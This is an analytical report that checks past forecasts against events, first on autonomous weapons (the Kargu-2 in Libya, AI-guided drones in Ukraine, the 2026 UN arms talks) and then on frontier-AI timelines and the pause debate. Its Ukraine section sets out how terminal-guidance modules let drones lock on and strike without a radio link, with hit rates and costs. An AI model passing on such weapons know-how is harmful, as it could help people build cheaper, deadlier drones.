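| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Fully autonomous weapons | "within 20 to 30 years" | 2032–2042 |
| Sweden, 2014 | No weapon without any human control or oversight | Not "in the near future" | None given |
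| Open letter, July 2015 | Deployment feasible | "within years, not decades" | About 2025, or 2035 at the latest |
| Human Rights Watch, November 2015 | Technology for fully autonomous weapons | "years, not decades, away" | About 2025, or 2035 at the latest |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2017 | No fully autonomous weapons | "for many years, if at all" | None given |

### Arkin and Sharkey on the laws of war

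An army can build a weapon that chooses its own targets long before it can build one that chooses them well. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, and forbid attacks that would do civilians excessive harm compared with the military gain. Whether a machine could apply these rules was therefore a separate question from whether it could be built, and the best-known person on each side of that dispute was a roboticist.

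Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology (not the Arkin who wrote about the laser ban) thought that robots might eventually obey the rules better than soldiers do. He proposed a piece of software called an ethical governor, which Human Rights Watch describes. It would hold the weapon's fire until a proposed attack had passed two tests:

- The software checks the attack against the laws of war and the army's own rules of engagement, with yes-or-no answers. Any violation stops the attack. Even a lawful attack goes ahead only if the robot's orders require it.
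- The software estimates the chance of success and the likely harm to civilians, and puts numbers on both. The robot may fire only if the attack keeps civilian harm to a minimum, given how much the target matters.

Arkin argued that a robot could take in more information than a soldier and process it faster, and that it would feel no anger or fear and would not shoot first to save itself. He said it could also watch how the human soldiers around it behaved. But he accepted that it was too early to know whether his "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks, would work, and in 2013 he backed a moratorium until somebody could show that it did.

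Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield doubted that the governor would receive reliable information. Software can forbid shooting civilians only if it can identify them. Fighters often wear no uniform, and a camera can detect a person with a rifle but not whether that person is attacking, surrendering or guarding sheep. Asked about Taranis, an experimental British combat aircraft, Sharkey said that such planes "certainly will not have the intelligence to discriminate between civilians and combatants".

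Sharkey had the stronger case about the machines that existed in 2012. The second test in Arkin's governor also requires numerical values for the target and for bystanders' lives, and no army has an agreed way of setting either. Arkin's point that robots would not act out of anger or fear is harder to dismiss. The UK Ministry of Defence, which presented both sides in 2011, noted that rage could not drive a robot to commit a massacre like My Lai in Vietnam.

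Neither man's claim is easy to score, because Arkin gave no date for what he said might become possible, and Sharkey's remark concerned an aircraft that never entered service. They also held robots to different standards. Arkin compared them with how soldiers behave in war, and Sharkey with what the law requires.

In Hammond's letter, the British government took a view close to Sharkey's on what machines could do, but the two drew opposite conclusions about whether a new treaty was needed. According to Article 36, Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, argued that it was unnecessary because existing law on weapons was "such as to prevent that development". Sharkey wanted a ban because he expected armies to use the weapons anyway. They disagreed about how governments behave, so better forecasts of the technology would not have settled the matter.

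### "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, while diplomats were meeting in Geneva, the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, released a short film called "Slaughterbots". In it, an executive on a stage presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill one person. He boasts that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Later, unknown attackers use such drones to murder politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the film shows what happens if somebody combines and shrinks existing technologies.

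In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence had already described aircraft weighing less than 25 grams that might carry weapons for use against people, be cheap enough to throw away and be hard to stop when used in large numbers. It also expected batteries, wind, rain and dust to cause problems, which the film does not show.

Scharre replied in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that December. He agreed that terrorists could build simple autonomous weapons, but denied that this would lead to massacres on the film's scale. In his view, the film's story required four things to be true:

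- Governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody would have an effective defence against them.
- Governments would be unable to keep military weapons out of terrorists' hands.
- Terrorists would be able to organise very large coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these assumptions questionable at best. He pointed out that armies were already working on ways to jam, net or shoot down small drones. Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine a month later that governments might well mass-produce the drones if no treaty stopped them, and that a few people could launch thousands of weapons that needed no pilots.

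Their answer deals well with Scharre's fourth point, because software would do most of the coordinating, but it does not settle the others. The two sides broadly agreed about what engineers could build but disagreed about who would buy it and how well defences would work. The film's makers gave no date and were warning of what would happen without a ban, so the only claim anyone could check at the time was that the components already existed.

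### Were blinding lasers a precedent?

When Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in May 2013, it cited the protocol on blinding lasers. Ecuador, Egypt, Chile, the Holy See and others later cited it too. According to TechSpot's *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*, Russia conceded in 2017 that states had banned prospective weapons before, but denied that this was a reason to ban autonomous weapons.

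Human Rights Watch compared the debates over blinding lasers and autonomous weapons in *Precedent for Preemption*. In both, people found the weapon repugnant, feared for civilians and expected it to spread to terrorists and repressive governments. They also disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited it, a question that a specific treaty could settle. Opponents of a ban feared that it would hold back useful technology, but the laser protocol did not restrict rangefinders or medical lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise avoid restricting self-driving cars.

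The argument about spread is weaker than it seems. Experts at the Red Cross meetings of 1990 and 1991 called the spread of blinding lasers "inevitable" if development continued. Their warning helped persuade governments to agree to a treaty, but the forecast was never tested, so the precedent does not show that such warnings are accurate.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied two weeks after the memorandum appeared. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, combined her own study of past weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts, which produced twelve conditions that make success more likely. Only one clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons: campaigners had managed to arouse public concern. The contrast with lasers was sharpest on four points:

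- Armies had other ways to do what a blinding laser did, including dazzlers. Autonomous weapons could react faster than any human and go where no human would survive.
- Governments knew exactly what they were giving up in 1995. In 2015 they could not agree on where existing weapons ended and "fully" autonomous ones began.
- No army had made blinding lasers part of its forces, whereas Crootof thought autonomous weapons were already in use.
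- Inspectors would struggle to detect a violation, because a weapon's autonomy is hidden in its software.

Human Rights Watch had admitted that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers would not have, but it concluded that this made a ban more urgent. That may be true, but it does not answer Crootof's question of whether states would accept a ban, because they will be reluctant to give up a weapon that might transform warfare.

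Crootof's case is weaker where it depends on her definition of autonomous weapons. If the treaty covered only machines that hunt people without meaningful human control, the ban would be narrower, and few armies could be said to have adopted the weapon by 2015. The ban would still be hard to verify. Crootof favoured regulation through a general convention on autonomous weapons, to which states could add separate agreements on matters such as accountability and the weapons' spread.

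## Autonomous weapons in use, 2020–2026: the forecasts checked

In April 2016 Turkey called the question of autonomous weapons "still hypothetical". Four years later in Libya, the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, became the first weapon that UN investigators linked to autonomous attacks on soldiers. It is an armed quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, much like the example in the 2015 open letter.

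### What the UN panel found in Libya

In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, the government in Tripoli began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's troops with Turkish help. A panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council in March 2021 that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the ICRC, reprints the passage, which made the Kargu-2 famous.

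Several news outlets suggested that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time. The panel's text doesn't establish this, for four reasons:

- The panel wrote "or", so it did not say which weapon made any particular attack.
- A drone that can attack without a radio link may still have had one. The panel did not say whether the crews used the autonomous mode, and it described the attacks as made "remotely".
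- The panel attributed no death to a Kargu-2. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, took the words "suffered significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces. In the panel's report they directly follow a mention of his Pantsir air-defence systems, and seem to refer to those.
- Missiles and howitzers took part in the same fighting, as Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out, so nobody can easily tell which weapon caused which casualties.

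The Kargu-2's design is better documented than its use. STM advertised that the drone's software could respond to targets such as vehicles and people. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu contrasts it with the Harpy, which hunts radars, because STM designed the Kargu-2 to attack people. This is reasonable evidence that a company was selling such a weapon by 2020, though it relies on the maker's description. The lack of proof of autonomous use is weak evidence that none occurred, because, as the analyst Zachary Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is steering it.

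### Drones that finish the attack themselves

There is much more evidence from the war in Ukraine, but most of it concerns a lower degree of autonomy. Both armies depend on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a soldier steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming breaks the radio link, and so can hills and buildings when the drone descends, so many drones miss in the last few hundred metres. Engineers can reduce this problem by attaching a small module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, as CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes. An attack then goes roughly like this:

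1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by video.
2. The pilot picks a target on the screen and the software locks on to it. By early 2025 the software could recognise targets at about 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions, and at 2 kilometres in the best conditions.
3. The radio link fails, or the pilot lets go of the controls.
4. The chip follows the target from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it.

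The most detailed figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine.

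This makes each hit much cheaper. If an ordinary FPV drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, the army spends about $3,300 on drones per hit. One widely used Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, reportedly costs about $50. If adding it raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, the cost per hit falls to about $730.

The real saving is probably smaller. Bondar based her study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers, who have products to sell. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, and a strike could count as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the study's hit rates on the day it came out, so its article is not independent confirmation.

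Few drones had such equipment at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By early 2026 more than 30 Ukrainian military formations were reportedly using the TFL-1. According to War Room (2025), both sides also adopted drones that avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control and makes autonomy less necessary.

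### Has a machine chosen a human target unaided?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a weapon using lethal force without a human decision. In GZERO's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (2025), Bondar said that armies had not yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. In October 2026 Ukrainian military officials still maintained that people decided when to use lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting closer, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026). Because Ukraine relies on Western support, it has a reason to give this assurance whether or not every unit keeps to it.

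The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator, mainly against vehicles. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select its own targets. These claims come from a manufacturer and from Russia's enemy, but both are plausible because software that recognises a tank for a pilot can also do so without one. In November 2026 activists said that armed drones able to strike independently had already appeared in conflict zones in a few cases but had not been widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

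None of these accounts documents a machine that picked out a person and killed them. The heads of the UN and the ICRC both want a treaty, so they would have had strong reason to publicise such a case. In August 2026 they issued a joint statement, quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, that described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral red line the world was "dangerously close" to crossing.

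### Who was right about timing

The verdicts depend heavily on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's loose definition covers machines that select targets of any kind. A narrower definition, close to the example in the open letter, covers only machines that select people. Britain's strict definition covers only machines that understand what their commander intends.

| Claim | Selects any target | Selects people | Understands intent |
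|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012: 20 to 30 years away | Underestimate, as the Harpy already existed | Underestimate, if STM described the Kargu-2 accurately | Still pending |
| Israel, 2013: "do not exist currently" | Wrong | Right, as far as anyone knows | Right |
| Open letter, 2015: feasible within years | Already true | About right | Not claimed |
| Russia, 2017: no working samples | Wrong | Doubtful by 2020 | Right |
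| UK Ministry of Defence, 2017: not "for many years, if at all" | Wrong | Underestimate, if STM described the Kargu-2 accurately | Not refuted |

The open letter gave the most accurate forecast of timing. Within five years, a company was offering roughly the weapon in the letter's example. Eleven years later, there is still no good evidence that armies routinely send such drones to hunt people, so a forecast of routine use would look less accurate.

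In 2012, Human Rights Watch underestimated how quickly autonomous weapons would be developed. It was campaigning for urgent action at the time, so exaggeration by campaigners does not explain the error. Its revised forecast of November 2015, which echoed the open letter, was about right.

The British ministry's 2011 note predicted little technical difficulty in letting an aircraft fire without approval, and that forecast has also held up well. Software that locks on to a target a pilot has chosen is now only a small step away from choosing the target. The note's estimate that artificial intelligence, as opposed to clever automation, would arrive between 2016 and 2026 is harder to judge. AI has advanced enormously since 2011, but people disagree about whether it meets the ministry's standard, and no army has publicly fielded a weapon that does. The 2017 statement that fully autonomous weapons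 might never exist remains unrefuted because of Britain's definition, but it gave the public very little idea of the drones of 2020.

### Cost and spread

The 2015 signatories were right that the weapons would need no costly or rare materials. Bondar found that Ukrainian engineers adapted free, publicly available image-recognition software and trained small models that run on cheap chips. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. The film "Slaughterbots" put the price of killing half a city at $25 million. At the prices above, that would buy about 45,000 FPV drones with guidance modules, so the film's figure was low for a large city but not absurd for a small one.

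Most of this evidence concerns drones whose pilots choose the target. It is still relevant to the forecast, because a drone that chose its own targets would use much the same hardware and differ mainly in its software.

The signatories' forecast that autonomous weapons would spread has only partly come true. Turkey supplied the Kargu-2 to one side in a civil war, and *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones. But there is no well-documented case of a terrorist group or criminal gang using a weapon that selects its own targets, though such groups do use ordinary piloted drones. The letter gave no date for the weapons' arrival on the black market, so this part of the forecast could still come true.

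Software may also spread differently from rifles. Bondar reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes its software much harder to reproduce. However, anyone who can train a similar model from public sources doesn't need to copy the software, so encryption probably delays the spread more than prevents it.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

Armies have mostly avoided testing whether machines can obey the laws of war, the question on which the roboticists Arkin and Sharkey disagreed. The ICRC told diplomats in August 2021 that armies used autonomous weapons mostly against certain military objects, for limited periods, under close supervision and away from civilians. In Ukraine the pilot normally chooses the target, so a high hit rate is evidence that the software can follow a vehicle, but not that it can recognise a civilian.

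Nasu argues that commanders can avoid most of the problem by sending such drones only where they expect no civilians. He admits that this doesn't protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom it is illegal to attack. Some of the men retreating in Libya may have been wounded or trying to surrender. Developers could train software to treat a dropped rifle as a sign of surrender, but an injured soldier may be unable to drop his. Bondar also found more basic weaknesses, including sensors that fail in bad weather and trouble following fast or camouflaged targets.

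The evidence so far supports Sharkey's doubts about the machines of the time. It neither supports nor refutes Arkin's hope that later ones might do better than soldiers. Testing that would require comparing the mistakes that drones and soldiers make in similar conditions, and nobody has published such a comparison.

On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing 168 people, more than 110 of them children, according to the Iranian authorities. It was the worst recent failure that investigators have linked to AI targeting, but it did not involve an autonomous weapon. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, cite a Military Times investigation that found a likely cause was people's reliance on the Pentagon's AI-driven intelligence system, which had used old data that still listed the school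 as a military compound. A rule requiring a person to approve each target would not have prevented the strike if that person had only the same data.

### Swarms and massacres

The mass killings by drone swarms depicted in "Slaughterbots" have not happened. In March 2025 Bondar described swarming, in which drones communicate and decide together, as limited to small experiments. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines remotely.

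Civilians have nevertheless suffered mass drone attacks. Russia has launched hundreds of long-range drones at Ukrainian cities in a single night, most of them aimed at locations people had chosen beforehand. In Kherson, Russian pilots have hunted individual civilians with ordinary FPV drones, and a UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that these attacks amounted to crimes against humanity. The film correctly predicted that somebody would use cheap drones to terrorise a population, but these attacks did not require autonomy.

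Scharre, who had called the film's assumptions questionable, has been more accurate so far. No government has openly mass-produced tiny drones for massacres, and soldiers shoot drones down and hang nets over roads to stop them. But jamming, one of the defences he mentioned, has become less reliable because some drones can now finish an attack without a radio link. Russell and his colleagues were warning about what could happen without a treaty, and there still isn't one, so their forecast could still prove correct.

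Newer forecasts are bolder. Kakissis reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. The warning gives a date, but "lead decisions" could describe anything from a planning tool to a drone that chooses whom to attack.

### How the case for a treaty changed

In 2012 and 2015 campaigners asked governments to ban autonomous weapons before they existed, but by 2026 they could no longer put it that way. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper for that year's talks, said that "Autonomous weapons are here" and that the aim was "not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC wanted to prohibit two types, those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict where, when and against which targets armies may use the rest.

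The change is partly in which organisation was speaking, because the ICRC had not led the original campaign for a total ban and had recommended much the same rules since 2021. But Stop Killer Robots, the coalition behind that campaign, now also particularly stresses weapons that target people.

This shift in definition is useful to supporters of a treaty. They can call the weapons a present danger under the loose definition and still call for prevention under the narrower one. The joint statement of August 2026 did both, warning of a line not yet crossed and declaring that autonomous weapons were "not part of a distant future", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported. The two claims are consistent, but a listener could easily take the second as evidence that machines were already hunting people.

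The narrower request also answers Crootof's 2015 objection that governments did not know what they would be giving up. A state could accept a ban on machines that target people and keep its Harpies. The ICRC said in 2021 that its proposals matched current military practice, which should make them easier to accept. But that practice may not last, because a drone that locks on to a target a person has chosen differs little from one that chooses the target itself.

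Opponents also shifted to arguments that do not depend on how advanced the weapons are. In 2017 Russia complained that there were no working samples to discuss. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that existing law already covered the technology, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

### The talks of November 2026

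Most governments had signalled in the UN General Assembly that they wanted action. In late 2023, 164 states voted for a resolution from Austria and 43 co-sponsors that stressed the urgency of the problem, as the ICRC noted. The Assembly passed further resolutions in 2024 and 2025. None of the three is binding, and the United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2025 one.

A group of government experts under the CCW did the detailed work. Its chair kept a draft known as the "rolling text", which the ICRC considered a sound basis for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. In September 2026 the group adopted a report. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, called the report heavily watered down.

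The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, it was still a proposal to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, delegates had dropped the prohibitions and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument rather than negotiate one.

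The experts have until the end of 2028 to write the text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

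Wan and colleagues think supporters should leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, with a deadline and majority voting. Governments did this for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008, and 111 states have joined the resulting convention. The United States, Russia and China never signed it, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would probably also start without the countries furthest ahead in building the weapons.

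## Forecasts in the debate over pausing frontier AI, 2023–2026

While diplomats argued over AI in weapons, campaigners asked companies to stop developing the most capable AI systems, whatever their use. This debate is less than four years old, and many of its forecasts cannot be judged yet because they run to 2030 or later. But it has an advantage over the older debates because several groups wrote down dates and numbers in advance and expected other people to check them.

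### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including scientists and business people.

The signatories wrote that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and asked whether anyone should build minds that might eventually outnumber and replace humans. They gave no date for this. They wanted the six months for writing shared safety rules, and did not expect any particular development by September 2023. The Hague delegates of 1899, by contrast, chose five years because they thought a useful airship might exist by then. The signatories argued mostly from hazard and partly from precedent, writing that "Society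 has hit pause on other technologies" and giving human cloning as an example.

A signature on the letter is poor evidence of what the signer thought AI would soon be able to do. Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for doubting that human-level AI is near, signed it because he worried about the unreliable systems already on sale. No laboratory stopped, so all forecasts since then concern a technology that companies went on developing, and the counterfactual problem hardly arises.

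On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000. The organisers later counted almost 65,000, among them eight Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The signatures show how widely people shared the concern, but few signatories had any record of forecasting AI.

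The call in the *Statement on Superintelligence* contains no date. The paragraph printed above it mentions only that many leading companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence "in the coming decade". The organisers used the term to mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Because companies can miss their goals, the statement would be consistent with superintelligence in 2027, in 2045 or never, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

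### "AI 2027" and the sceptics

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors did commit to dates in "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company month by month. Early in 2027, the company's AI takes over all the programming. This speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that does more of the research, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligence. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the expected result as an extreme acceleration of science and economic growth.

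The authors based the scenario on the dates they thought most likely, which were earlier than their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50%. Events can therefore happen later than in the scenario without showing that the authors' forecasts were wrong.

In the same month, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made nearly the opposite forecast. They compared AI to electricity and the internet. In their view, people first invent a method, then build products with it, and then other people and firms adopt them, and each stage has its own speed limit. They expected the large economic and social effects to take decades. They rejected the idea of a fast takeoff like the one in "AI 2027" and called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They presented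 this as the median outcome and gave no probabilities.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, declined to sign the 2023 letter because he disagreed with its premise. In April 2023 he argued that nobody had a blueprint for human-level AI, so writing safety rules for it was like designing seat belts for a car that didn't exist. Mahan had said much the same about gas shells in 1899. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within three to five years a new kind of system would replace language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and that nobody sensible would then build an AI system around them.

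That forecast runs until January 2030, though the strongest systems of late 2026 are still built around language models. In January 2022 he had earlier claimed that a model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. That claim proved wrong about a year later, when chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

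The best evidence about forecasting skill comes from a tournament that ended shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so its participants were not taking sides over a pause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded its 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting world events, and the others were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics.

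By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. Four of these were about AI's performance on particular tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
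| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

At the olympiad, the world's best school-age mathematicians have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six new problems. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the year in which AI would win gold. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

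Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the olympiad question, the experts gave the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The ratios for all four questions multiply to about 65, but that figure overstates the evidence that the experts understood AI better, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results. The evidence is closer in strength to one or two independent results.

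Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage also disappears. The two groups had nearly identical accuracy, and individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants also did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to be capturing 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it turned out to be.

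### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared later and more detailed forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd, a writer, had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and he made some of the forecasts himself as a member of an expert panel.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
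|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
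| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecast of AI performance on FrontierMath was higher than most people's but still far too low. He had not expected a score as high as 94 per cent until about 2030.

Forecasts about research mathematics were the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus dismissed his forecast as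 "pure fantasy".

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is convincing for test scores, but he scored the forecasts before their deadlines, which biases the result toward underestimates. Revenue could pass the superforecasters' $90 billion in July, but nobody could know that a December forecast was too high until December. Todd's own forecast, that the frontier companies' combined revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Even so, the margins on the two tests are too large for early scoring to explain.

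A less flattering count comes from a website, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August 2026 five of its twelve forecasts had fallen due and only the olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures were these:

- Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021;
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
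- a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by then;
- a prediction by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Five predictions is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest ones. Its results also conflict with Todd's findings less than they seem to. He too found company leaders over-optimistic, and suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Three of the four failed predictions were about what AI would do in ordinary workplaces, while the largest underestimates were of its performance on tests. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one.

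### Is "AI 2027" on schedule?

Kokotajlo's group has graded its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured each quantity's change by the end of 2025 as a share of the change they had predicted. They found that overall progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75 per cent.

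The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5 per cent, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo also admitted an error in one of the original graphs. The length of the programming tasks AI could do grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace their model actually implied.

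"AI 2027" set its 2027 events about 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress runs at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, dividing those figures by 0.65 moves the events to between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, the range the authors gave. Dividing by 0.75 gives roughly August 2027 to December 2028. On the evidence up to the summer of 2026, "AI 2027" moderately overestimated the speed of progress but was closer than nearly every more cautious forecast. Todd ranks it among the most accurate.

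None of this tests the forecast that made the scenario famous, an intelligence explosion in 2027, because steady progress in 2025 and 2026 could occur whether or not an explosion followed.

### Can AI do AI research?

An intelligence explosion depends on AI automating AI research, and companies have set themselves deadlines for this. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

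OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, a second report with the same main title, makes the claim easier to judge. In October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The results depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

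The two reports are consistent. A system can fail more than half of all half-day tasks and still meet the definition of an intern, because the definition requires only that it can do work lasting several days with a person directing it, while the November figure counts only unaided successes. Altman's forecast was about right by OpenAI's definition. But OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, and a stricter reader could reasonably say that the intern was not yet reliable.

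METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. The evaluators would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic let them see much of its private data but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways.

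This estimate changed the forecasts of the "AI 2027" authors more than anything else that year. Their views had already been moving:

- At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers was late 2029. By April it was the middle of 2028, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.
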